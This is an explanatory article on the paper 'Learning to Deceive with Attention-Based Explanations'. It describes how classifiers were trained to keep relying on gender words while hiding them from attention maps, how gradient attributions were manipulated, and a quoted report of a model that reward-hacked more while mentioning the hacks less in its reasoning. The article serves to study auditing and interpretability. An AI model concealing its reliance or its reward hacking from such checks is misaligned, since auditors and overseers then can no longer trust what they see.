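# "Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations": a negative result about attention as explanation

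## Attention weights and why they were read as explanations

Attention is a component of most neural networks that process language. For each prediction, it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a number between 0 and 1, called its attention weight. Researchers have often presented these weights as an explanation of which words a model used. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues trained models that kept relying on gender pronouns and other chosen words while giving them almost no attention weight. The models mostly kept their accuracy. People who looked at the resulting attention maps, in which tokens are shaded by weight, did not suspect that gender had influenced the predictions. The finding counts particularly against inspecting the weights to confirm that a model ignores something it should ignore, as an auditor checking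 for discrimination might do.

Pruthi and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 17 September 2019 and a revised version on 6 April 2020. They presented it on 7 July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing. Jain and Wallace (2019) had already challenged reading attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation*, which appeared earlier in 2019.

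### How attention works

Attention comes from machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole source sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described a network that instead kept one vector for each source word and computed a new weighted sum of those vectors for each word of the translation. A text classifier can use the same method, usually with a single weighted sum for the whole text.

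The computation has three steps. The network first turns each token i into a vector hᵢ, the token's representation. A small learned function then gives each representation a score eᵢ, and an operation called softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights add up to 1. Finally the network multiplies each representation by its weight and adds up the results:

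c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The classifier computes its prediction from c. Ordinary training adjusts the scoring function together with the rest of the network only to make the predictions more accurate, without any labels for which words should get weight.

For example, a classifier might predict whether a person is a surgeon from the text "she performs surgery." The numbers in this example are invented, and each representation is only two numbers long.

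| Token | Score e | exp(e), rounded | Weight α | Representation h | α × h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 1.79 | 6 | 0.6 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| performs | 1.10 | 3 | 0.3 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.3) |
| surgery | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | (1, 6) | (0.1, 0.6) |

Adding the last column gives c = (1.3, 0.9). Suppose the final layer uses the second number, 0.9, as its evidence for "surgeon". Two-thirds of that evidence comes from "surgery", the token with the smallest weight. An attention map would shade "she" darkest, although "she" adds nothing to the second number. A token's weight sets how much its representation counts in the sum, but the token's effect on the prediction also depends on what the representation contains and how the final layer uses it.

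A further complication, which matters more in practice, is that in most models hᵢ does not represent word i alone. Bahdanau and colleagues built each representation from the words before and after it, so it held information about the entire sentence, with an emphasis on nearby words. In such a network, the vector at the position of "surgery" can carry the information that the sentence began with "she". An attention map shades individual words, but the weights apply to these blended representations. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, give this as one of their main reasons for not using attention to measure the importance of inputs, because the weights describe a single point in the computation and the mixing may already have happened by then.

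### Three kinds of classifier

Pruthi and colleagues ran their classification experiments on three designs, which differ in how much mixing takes place before the final weighted sum.

The simplest model applies attention directly to word embeddings. An embedding is a vector that the model stores for each word in its vocabulary, so "surgery" has the same representation in every sentence. No information passes between positions before attention is applied, so the word "she" can affect c only through its own score and vector.

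A BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory) with attention adds a recurrent network between the embeddings and the weighted sum. One part of this network processes the text from left to right, updating a running summary at each token. A second part does the same from right to left, and hᵢ joins the two summaries at position i. According to Bastings and Filippova, this was the typical model in the early dispute over attention. Its single attention mechanism produces one weight per token, so its attention map is simple.

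BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer, a network that stacks many layers of attention. Its base version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. Each head is a separate attention mechanism with its own learned parameters. Within a head, every token has a query vector and a key vector. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' number of dimensions (64 here, so the divisor is 8). Each token then receives its own sum over all the tokens in the text, weighted according to these scores.

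For classification, BERT places a special token called CLS at the start of the text, and the classifier predicts from the final vector at that position. Anyone who wants a single attention map has to choose a layer and a head, or combine several. By the twelfth layer, the eleven earlier layers may already have mixed information between tokens.

### From weights to reasons

Attention weights have been read as explanations since the mechanism was introduced. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights as grids, with source words along one side and translated words along the other, and took the plots to show which source positions "were considered more important" for each output word. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", the third word of the English phrase, rather than on the first. Anyone who knows both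 languages can see that this is correct. Classification offers no comparable check, because there is no reference list of the words a model should use to tell physicians from surgeons.

Researchers still came to read attention weights as explanations, including in medicine. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built RETAIN, an attention model for health records, and tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients. They said its attention detected influential past visits and the significant clinical variables within them, and offered this as a way to keep a neural network's accuracy without losing interpretability.

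Attention weights appealed partly because they were convenient, since attention supplies one number per input token without extra computation. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) give a better reason: the weights connect the input to the rest of the network, and training shapes them for the task. It seems natural to suppose that a network trained to predict well will put weight where the useful information is. Jain and Wallace wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally evaluated the assumption that highly weighted words are responsible for a model's output. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) add that people seldom stated this assumption explicitly.

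Attention weights are still read as explanations. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks*, an overview from January 2026, presents them as a way to inspect which input positions influence each output, though with a warning against over-interpretation.

Researchers studying discrimination also read attention weights as explanations when they audited occupation classifiers. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text after the opening sentence. One classifier was a recurrent network with attention, similar to the BiLSTM but with a simpler recurrent unit. They chose it partly because they expected it to be easy to interpret. They wrote that the attention weights "indicate which tokens are most predictive." In their example, a biography of Bill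 Gates, the model predicted "software engineer" and put very large weights on "software" and "architect".

De-Arteaga and colleagues then used the weights to look for hidden signals of gender. After deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", they trained a separate network to guess gender from the remaining text. It was right 68.2% of the time on a test set balanced between men and women. This network gave the most total attention to the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". They next compared two occupation classifiers, one trained with the explicit gender words and one without. The classifier trained without them gave more attention to "women" in every occupation, which they took as a sign that it was using the word as a substitute for the missing pronouns.

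In the same audit, the team also removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the other gender words ("she" for "he" and so on) and counted how many predictions changed. For the recurrent network, 4.6% changed, or roughly 4,600 of the 99,335 biographies. This is direct evidence of reliance, meaning that the model uses a token to reach its prediction, whatever attention weight the token gets. The claim about "women" as a substitute is weaker because it depends on what the weights mean.

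### What an auditor has to infer

De-Arteaga and colleagues took high attention weight on a word as a sign that the model was using it. Evidence for that claim is not evidence that the model ignores words with low weight, though the two claims are easy to confuse. Even if every heavily weighted word mattered, some lightly weighted words could matter too.

An auditor searching for bias can treat a darkly shaded pronoun as a lead, and a false lead wastes only some effort. But clearing a model requires inferring from a token's low attention that the model does not rely on it, and if that inference is wrong, a discriminatory model passes. The inference fails in the three-token example, where "surgery" supplies most of the evidence despite a weight of 0.1. Pruthi and colleagues designed their experiments to test this inference.

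Testing either claim requires a measure of reliance that does not come from the attention weights. One option is to swap words, and another is gradient-based attribution, which scores each token using the gradient of the output with respect to the token's vector. Bastings and Filippova distinguish two versions. The size of the gradient measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the token's vector. Multiplying the gradient by the vector itself measures saliency, an estimate of how much the token contributed to the prediction.

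In the invented example, with the attention weights held fixed, the sensitivities of "she", "performs" and "surgery" are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, identical to the weights, but the saliencies are 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Another advantage of gradients is that, in a BiLSTM or BERT, they can cover the whole path from the word embeddings to the output, including information that travels through neighbouring positions.

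Gradients can also be misleading, because they can shrink towards zero in a well-fitted network even where a token matters. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some of these methods have proved unreliable. Deleting a token can give a different result again. Without "she", the weights in the example become 0.75 and 0.25, and the evidence for "surgeon" rises from 0.9 to 2.25. So "she" affected the output by drawing weight away from the other two words.

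### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing, and an explanation can be one without the other. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people's opinions cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

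Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), concluding that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness. An auditor needs faithfulness. Bibal and colleagues read the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues as proof that a plausible explanation need not be faithful.

The paper is a negative result because it shows by counterexample that attention weights cannot be trusted to reveal which words a model relies on. One model that demonstrably relies on a word while giving it almost no weight refutes the general rule that low attention means no reliance. It does not show how often models behave this way without being trained to.

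Jacovi and Goldberg, who cite the 2019 preprint as one example, think the field produces too many refutations of this type. They argue that every explanation simplifies the model it describes, so a determined search will find a counterexample to any method. They think it would be more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. That seems right for a developer debugging their own model. An auditor has more reason to worry about counterexamples, because the company under audit trains the model and could build one on purpose.

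## Training models to hide the words they rely on

Pruthi and colleagues first listed the tokens that a model should not be seen to rely on, such as "he", "she", "Mr" and "Ms", and called them impermissible tokens. They then added a term to the training objective that penalized attention to these tokens. The usual loss still rewarded accurate predictions, so a model did best if it kept using the gender words while moving its attention weight elsewhere.

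### The penalty

For a text of n tokens, let α be the list of attention weights and m a list of n zeros and ones. The entry mᵢ is 1 if token i is impermissible and 0 if it is not. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives αᵀm, the total attention weight on the impermissible tokens. The penalty is

R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

The attention weights add up to 1, so 1 − αᵀm is the total weight on all tokens except the impermissible ones. The coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalizes attention to impermissible tokens, and λ = 0 means no manipulation.

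After ordinary training to tell surgeons from other physicians, the simplest model put an average of 51.4% of its attention on gender words. For a text with that total, R = −λ log(0.486) = 0.72λ. Training with the penalty reduced the average to 1.3%, and at that total R = −λ log(0.987) = 0.013λ. Under cross-entropy, the standard measure of loss, a classifier that gives each of two answers a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. At λ = 1, the penalty for leaving the attention unchanged would therefore be about as large as the loss from guessing the occupation.

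BERT has many attention heads, so it produces many such totals for one text. Pruthi and colleagues tried two versions of the penalty for it, where H is the set of heads:

Mean over heads: R = −(λ/|H|) Σₕ log(1 − αₕᵀm)

Worst head: R = −λ minₕ log(1 − αₕᵀm)

They added the second version because an auditor might look through the heads one by one, and a single head with most of its weight on "she" would reveal that the model relies on that word. The minimum picks out the head with the highest total, because the logarithm is lowest for that head. Suppose three heads have totals of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Their separate penalties are 2.30λ, 0.11λ and 0. The mean version gives a penalty of 0.80λ, and the worst-head version gives 2.30λ.

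The team trained classifiers with λ at 0, 0.1 and 1, and saved a candidate model after each pass through the training data. Among the candidates whose accuracy was within 2% of the original model's, they chose the one with the lowest attention mass. Attention mass is the total attention weight on impermissible tokens, averaged over examples and given as a percentage. They chose the model on a development set and reported results on separate test data. This selection rule favours the result they were looking for, but a developer who wanted to mislead an auditor would choose a model the same way.

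### Four tasks and a test of reliance

A low attention weight is misleading only if the model still uses the token. To check this, Pruthi and colleagues trained comparison models on texts from which they had deleted or anonymised the impermissible tokens. A manipulated model that clearly outperforms its comparison model must be using those tokens. Because this comparison is made over a whole test set, it does not identify which individual predictions depended on gender.

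The occupation task used biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, limited to surgeons and non-surgeon physicians. More than 80% of the surgeons were men. To encourage the models to rely on gender, Pruthi and colleagues kept only one in ten of the female surgeons and one in ten of the male physicians, which left more than 40 male surgeons for every female one. Because of this change, the experiment doesn't show how much a classifier trained on the original biographies would rely on gender.

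The gender identification task used Wikipedia biographies labelled male or female purely by their pronouns, and excluded any biography with no gender pronouns or with both kinds. A model that uses the pronouns can therefore reach 100% accuracy. The sentiment task joined each film review to an unrelated opening sentence from Wikipedia and made every word of the review impermissible, so a model that doesn't use the review can only guess. The last task was to predict from a reference letter whether a graduate school had accepted the student. The impermissible tokens were the student's rank and percentile, which appeared at the end of the letter.

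The table gives the results for λ = 1. BERT's figures are for the worst-head version, so its attention mass comes from the head with the most impermissible attention.

| Task | Model | Accuracy without the tokens | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Attention mass, ordinary training | Attention mass, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Embedding | 93.8% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 51.4% | 1.3% |
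| Occupation | BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 50.3% | under 0.01% |
| Occupation | BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.4% | 99.7% | under 0.001% |
| Gender | Embedding | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Gender | BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | under 0.000001% |
| Gender | BERT | 72.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | under 0.0001% |
| Sentiment | Embedding | 48.9% | 70.7% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 8.7% |
| Sentiment | BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 61.0% | 77.7% | 0.07% |
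| Sentiment | BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 96.2% | under 0.001% |
| Letters | Embedding | 74.2% | 77.5% | 76.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Letters | BiLSTM | 74.7% | 77.5% | 74.2% | 4.9% | under 0.01% |
| Letters | BERT | 68.2% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 28.9% | under 0.01% |

On the occupation task, the embedding model lost 0.1 points of accuracy while its attention mass fell from 51.4% to 1.3%. It still beat the comparison model by 2.4 points, or about 120 of the 5,037 test biographies. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it is modest because the other words in a biography already identify most surgeons. The gender task gives much stronger evidence of reliance on the hidden words. The manipulated embedding model put only 0.8% of its attention on the pronouns but was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the model trained without pronouns.

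On the sentiment task, BERT kept an accuracy of 90.2% even though every attention head gave less than 0.001% of its attention to the review, which contains all the useful evidence.

On sentiment, the two smaller models could not lower their attention to the review and stay accurate. At λ = 1 the embedding model did no better than guessing, and 8.7% of its attention stayed on the review. With the weaker penalty of λ = 0.1 it kept 67.9% accuracy, but its attention mass was 36.4%, so it had hidden very little. The BiLSTM's attention mass dropped almost to zero, and its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%. That is 12 points above its comparison model, so it still used the review to some extent. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these models had too few parameters to do both. Hiding may also be harder on this task, since it involves a whole vocabulary of opinion words instead of a few pronouns.

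The BiLSTM also failed on reference letters at λ = 1. Its accuracy of 74.2% was slightly below the 74.7% it reached without rank and percentile, so there is no sign that it was still using them. In this case, low attention seems to have accompanied low reliance. At λ = 0.1 it kept 76.9% accuracy, but its attention mass on them fell only from 4.9% to 3.9%.

On the reference letters, the embedding model trained without manipulation gave "rank" and "percentile" 2.3% of its attention, not much more than their 1.6% share of the tokens. Yet removing them lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. An auditor who looked only for words with high attention could have missed them even in this unmanipulated model.

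### Translation and other sequence tasks

Pruthi and colleagues also tested models that produce a sequence of tokens. Three of the tasks were artificial: copying a sequence, reversing it, and swapping the tokens within each pair. In these tasks every output token has exactly one correct source token, and the penalty applied to attention on that token. Models trained without the penalty put 94% to 99% of their attention on it. With the penalty coefficient λ set to 1, that share fell to 0.03% or less, while accuracy was 99.8% on swapping and reversing and 92.9% on copying.

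The researchers compared these models with two others, one that weighted all source tokens equally and one without attention. The manipulated models generally did better than both, but on copying, the equal-weight model scored 93.8%, slightly higher than the manipulated model trained with λ = 1.

Hiding the alignment reduced quality more in English-to-German translation. The team measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. At λ = 1, BLEU fell from 24.4 to 20.6 and attention mass fell from 20.6% to 1.1%. At the milder λ = 0.1, BLEU fell by only 0.7 points and attention mass fell to 7.0%. The choice of impermissible tokens is also less certain in this task, because it comes from an automatic alignment tool.

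### How the models kept their accuracy

The BiLSTM mixes information between neighbouring words before attention, and a manipulated model could use this mixing. To test for this, Pruthi and colleagues took manipulated models trained on gender identification and set the attention weights of all pronouns to exactly zero. The BiLSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, so it hardly used the vectors at the pronouns' positions and got the gender information from other words' vectors.

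The embedding model has no such route. When the team set its attention weights on pronouns to zero, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing and worse than the 66.8% of a model trained without pronouns. The model had been getting almost all the information it used through the 0.8% of attention that remained on pronouns.

A token with such a small weight can still have a large effect on the output because the model can make the token's vector longer. A vector 50 times as long makes up for a weight 50 times as small. These models compute a token's score as the dot product of its vector with a learned query vector, so a longer vector could raise the score and increase the attention weight again. The model avoids this if the vector grows in a direction that does not raise the score.

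Suppose a text contains only "she" and "medicine". The query vector is (0, 1), so a token's score is the second number in its vector. For "medicine", that number is always 0. The final layer uses only the first number.

| Training | Vector of "she" | Score | Weight | Contribution to the first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| With penalty | (100, −4.6) | −4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |

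The word "she" has the same effect on the prediction in both rows, but the penalty falls from 0.69λ to 0.01λ. Pruthi and colleagues observed this pattern in the embedding model for gender identification, where the pronouns' vectors grew considerably longer during training. The BiLSTM's pronoun vectors did not, presumably because that model could more easily pass the information through neighbouring words. An auditor could detect the longer vectors by multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector, but that would not reveal information that had already moved to another position.

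Models can also learn different workarounds when only the random seed (the number that fixes a network's starting values) changes. In the sequence tasks, some manipulated models put their attention one or two positions away from the correct source token. Others put all of it on the first position, whatever the output token. An auditor who can recognise one of these patterns could still miss the other.

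### What the BERT result depends on

BERT, like the BiLSTM, would normally pass information from impermissible tokens into the representations of other tokens, but Pruthi and colleagues prevented this. They let impermissible tokens attend only to one another, and restricted all other words in the same way. Only CLS, the token from which BERT predicts, could attend to both groups, and no other token could attend to CLS. Gender could therefore influence the prediction only if CLS attended to the gender words, and the team penalised that attention.

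"Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" does not specify which of BERT's 12 layers had the penalty on attention to the gender words, and the strength of the result depends on this. If the penalty covered every layer, then all 144 heads gave the gender words almost no weight, and BERT must have passed the information through tiny weights, much as the embedding model did. An auditor could then have looked at every attention map from CLS without seeing that BERT used those words. But if the penalty covered only the last layer, CLS could have collected the information in the first eleven and carried it forward in its own vector. The last layer's map would still be misleading, but the earlier ones might show heavy weight on the gender words. Either way, the figures support the weaker conclusion that BERT can rely on words that look unimportant in the layers a developer has chosen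 to manipulate.

Showing that BERT relied on the impermissible tokens also requires a comparison model trained without them. The code that Pruthi and colleagues released did not include this step for BERT. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, had to write it themselves to reproduce the experiments. They also built a second version of the BERT experiments with newer software to avoid relying entirely on the original code.

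### Gradients and written reasoning

Developers can manipulate gradient-based attribution too, so an auditor who uses it instead of attention can still be misled. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed this on the same task of telling surgeons from physicians, with the same resampling. In the original BERT classifier, gender pronouns received 15.2% more gradient attribution than the average token. In the manipulated classifier they received 55.9% less, while accuracy fell only from 95.85% to 95.53%.

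The manipulation largely failed on integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual text. The method scored pronouns 42.7% above the average token before the manipulation and 53.9% above it afterwards. Its scores depend on how the output changes along the whole path, which is hard to distort without changing the predictions. But under a stronger version of the manipulation, on sentiment, the method ranked the first word of the text highest in 47.8% of cases, up from 2.2%.

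The attention penalty changes the route information takes to the prediction, and the attention map shows the weights the model really uses. Wang and colleagues instead left the predictions almost unchanged and distorted how the output responds to very small changes in the input. The word-swapping test that De-Arteaga and colleagues used would work despite either manipulation, because it compares outputs directly.

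A more recent case comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. It describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. The analysis looked at reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task as intended. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

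Google found this effect in an existing run, whereas Pruthi and colleagues set out to produce misleading attention maps. Written reasoning is also text that the model generates, so a reader can find an admission in it, unlike in an attention map. The concealment was also less complete in Google's run, where the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, while most of the manipulated classifiers had almost no attention left on the words they were using.

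## What readers learn from attention maps

A manipulated attention map misleads an auditor only if the auditor trusts it. To test whether people do, Pruthi and colleagues showed maps from three occupation classifiers to three graduate students who were proficient in English and knew nothing about the project. The classifiers were all BiLSTMs that relied on gender and distinguished surgeons from other physicians with about 96% accuracy.

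### The survey

One classifier was trained normally, and another was trained with the penalty on attention to gender words. The third was trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, which makes a model's attention weights differ as much as possible from those of an ordinary model. Each student looked at 50 examples from each classifier, and the order of the three sets varied between students. Students were told that darker shading marked the words thought to be responsible for a prediction.

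For each example, the students were asked whether the person's gender had influenced the prediction, and answered either "yes, I suspect" or "no, I have no reason to suspect". After each set of 50 examples, they also rated how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the model's predictions, from 1 (the words do not determine the predictions) to 4 (they significantly determine them).

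| Classifier | Predictions where readers suspected gender | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's method | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

In most examples, the maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method put all their weight on a single uninformative word, so nobody trusted them. The penalty in "Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" removed weight only from gender words, so the resulting maps still shaded relevant words such as "medicine".

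The students agreed almost perfectly about gender, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If that figure covers all 150 examples, they disagreed on about two.

### What three readers can show

Each average trust score comes from three ratings, so 3.00 means the ratings added up to 9 and 2.67 means they added up to 8. The gap between the ordinary and manipulated maps therefore amounts to one student's rating changing by one point. Three ratings are too few to show whether people in general would trust the manipulated maps less. The score of 1.00 is clearer, since all three students must have chosen the lowest rating.

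The 0% figures do not depend on one student's rating, but they support a weaker conclusion than the one Pruthi and colleagues drew. Their abstract describes people deceived into thinking that the predictions do not rely on gender, whereas the students only answered that they had no reason to suspect such reliance. The students also answered "no" every time for the Wiegreffe–Pinter maps, which they thought revealed nothing about the model, so they can't have concluded from those maps that it ignored gender.

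The evidence of deception is stronger for the penalty maps, because the students found them fairly trustworthy and still saw no sign that the model used gender. A model may pass a real audit just because the auditors have no reason to suspect it.

The near-perfect agreement suggests that the students simply answered "yes" when a gender word was shaded. The instructions encouraged this, and the students had little other evidence. They could not change "she" to "he" and see whether the prediction changed. So the survey shows that people read attention maps literally when they have no other evidence, but it doesn't show that a map would outweigh evidence of bias from another test.

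Pruthi and colleagues also did not include a model that ignores gender, so the survey can't measure whether readers tell biased models from unbiased ones. An unbiased model may still give "she" a large weight, and readers would probably suspect it too. The 66% figure isn't a detection rate either, because nobody checked which individual predictions depended on gender. A biography's other words often suffice to identify a surgeon, so some of the students' suspicions could have been wrong.

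Pruthi and colleagues published the highlighted examples and their code. Other researchers could use them to repeat the survey with more readers and add maps from a model trained without gender words.

### Teaching a student model

Four of the paper's five authors later worked on *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), which scores explanations by how well they help one model learn to imitate another, without asking for people's opinions. A teacher model labels a set of texts, and a student model learns to imitate those labels. Some students also receive highlights showing which words were important to the teacher, according to the explanation method being tested. The score is the student's simulation accuracy, the share of new texts on which it gives the same answer as the teacher. A method is useful if its highlights raise this accuracy above that of a student trained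 without any.

The students see highlights only during training. If they also saw them during the test, the highlights could reveal the answer, for example by marking the first words of a text for "positive" and the next few for "negative". Pruthi and colleagues included such a code as a check, and it reduced the accuracy of a BERT-base student from 91.5% to 82.8%.

The teacher was an ordinarily trained BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. Each explanation method highlighted the 10% of tokens that it scored highest. The researchers trained the student on the highlights in two ways. Attention regularization pushes the student's attention towards the highlighted tokens, while multitask learning trains the student to predict both the label and which tokens are highlighted.

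The table gives simulation accuracy for four students. The first three learned from 1,000 reviews through attention regularization. The fourth has no attention mechanism, so it learned from 4,000 reviews through multitask learning. LIME fits a simple linear model to the teacher's outputs on many altered copies of a text. Layer conductance is related to integrated gradients but scores the neurons in one layer.

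| Highlights | BERT-base | BERT-large | BiLSTM with attention | BiLSTM without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 78.2% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.7% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.4% | 80.8% | 78.8% |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 93.4% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 94.0% | 81.1% | 78.1% |

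Attention ranked first for both BERT students. It also came first when they used multitask learning, so the result is probably not just due to attention regularization favouring attention highlights. The result was less consistent for the BiLSTM students, and layer conductance did slightly better in both settings shown here.

The last column also shows a weakness of the test. Random highlights raised accuracy by 4.7 points, although they contain no information about the teacher, and attention highlights raised it only 2.3 points more. The code that gives away the answer also raised this student's accuracy, to 77.4%, so the protection against it did not work equally well for every student.

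A high score does not prove that an explanation is faithful either. A student may benefit from highlights on any opinion words, whether or not the teacher relied on them. Attention and integrated gradients both helped the BERT students, but only 24% of the words they highlighted were the same, compared with about 10% for two random selections.

The paper has more direct evidence on faithfulness. When the researchers deleted the words with the most attention, the teacher's output fell by an average of 0.28, compared with 0.04 for random words. This suggests that the heavily weighted words did matter in this ordinarily trained BERT, although deletion produces unnatural texts, which can change a model's output for other reasons. Deleting the words LIME ranked highest caused the largest drop, 0.32, even though LIME's highlights helped the BERT-base student little.

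### Thirty crowdworkers

In the same study, Pruthi and colleagues also tried the test on people. They divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups and gave each person 60 film reviews. The first 40 came with highlights explaining the teacher's predictions. The crowdworkers then had to guess the teacher's predictions for the other 20, without highlights. The researchers chose the reviews so that the teacher was wrong about half of them, because otherwise people could have scored well just by judging the reviews correctly.

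Average accuracy was 69% with attention highlights, 68% with LIME and 75% with random highlights. Individual scores varied widely, and none of the differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value, for random highlights against attention, was 0.14). These results provide no evidence that attention maps helped people predict what the model would do, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people need more than a few fixed examples to learn how a model behaves, and suggest letting them try their own inputs.

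The crowdworkers had to apply what they had learned to new texts. This is harder than the task in the survey of graduate students, who only had to say whether a map gave them grounds for suspicion. Maps from an unmanipulated model gave the crowdworkers no measurable advantage.

### Why attention can do well in one paper and fail in the other

The two papers are compatible because their models were trained differently. The occupation classifiers in the earlier paper were trained with a penalty that pushed attention away from useful words, while the teacher in *Evaluating Explanations* had no such penalty. Attention can therefore be informative in models like the teacher and still be useless for auditing a developer who is free to train models like the classifiers.

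"Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations" and the teacher–student test also examined different inferences. The student models benefited from knowing which 10% of the words had the most attention. A reader who concludes that a model ignores gender relies on the words with little attention, which the teacher–student test does not examine. A manipulated occupation classifier might even do well as a teacher, because its maps would still highlight "medicine" and other useful words, and the student could learn the effect of gender from the teacher's predictions.

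### How far to trust the teacher–student test

Later work gives reasons for caution about both low and high scores. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared the teacher–student test with one that uses a language model as the reader. They had Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 answer questions about passages. The reader, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. Hong and Roth measured how much an explanation of the first answer improved these predictions.

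Naming the sentence that had most influenced the first answer raised GPT-5-mini's share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 points, depending on the model being explained. For Llama 3, the gain was 16.9 points, against 4.5 for a randomly chosen sentence, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right sentence. But when Hong and Roth trained student models on the same explanations, the change was between −1.0 and +0.2 points. A low score in the teacher–student test therefore doesn't mean that an explanation is uninformative, since a reader may be able to use information that a student fails to learn from.

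The two tests agreed better on the step-by-step reasoning that models wrote before answering. For Llama 3, this reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions by 24.0 points and the student's by 15.3. Much of the benefit was not specific to Llama 3, since its reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by showing how to answer questions about the passage.

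Hong and Roth left out attention, partly because researchers still disagree about whether it is a faithful explanation. Their results are therefore relevant to the test's reliability but do not overturn attention's first place in the earlier ranking.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) ran a teacher–student test on translation, and attention again did well. They inserted maps from a trained translation model into the attention layers of a smaller student model. For German to English, attention maps raised the student's BLEU score from 25.8 to 45.8, and integrated gradients raised it to 35.4. These gains are not comparable to those in *Evaluating Explanations*, because the student received the maps during testing as well as training. The maps had been computed with the correct translation, so they could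 reveal part of the answer.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then trained a separate transformer to reproduce the maps from each explanation method. The better it recovered the three most important source words for each translated word, the more those maps had helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. Attention maps may therefore score well partly because they suit a transformer student, not only because they describe the teacher accurately. That would fit the earlier results, where attention had a clear lead with BERT students but not with BiLSTMs.

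High scores can also come from knowing the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's predictions, scored above 70%. It must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier on its own.

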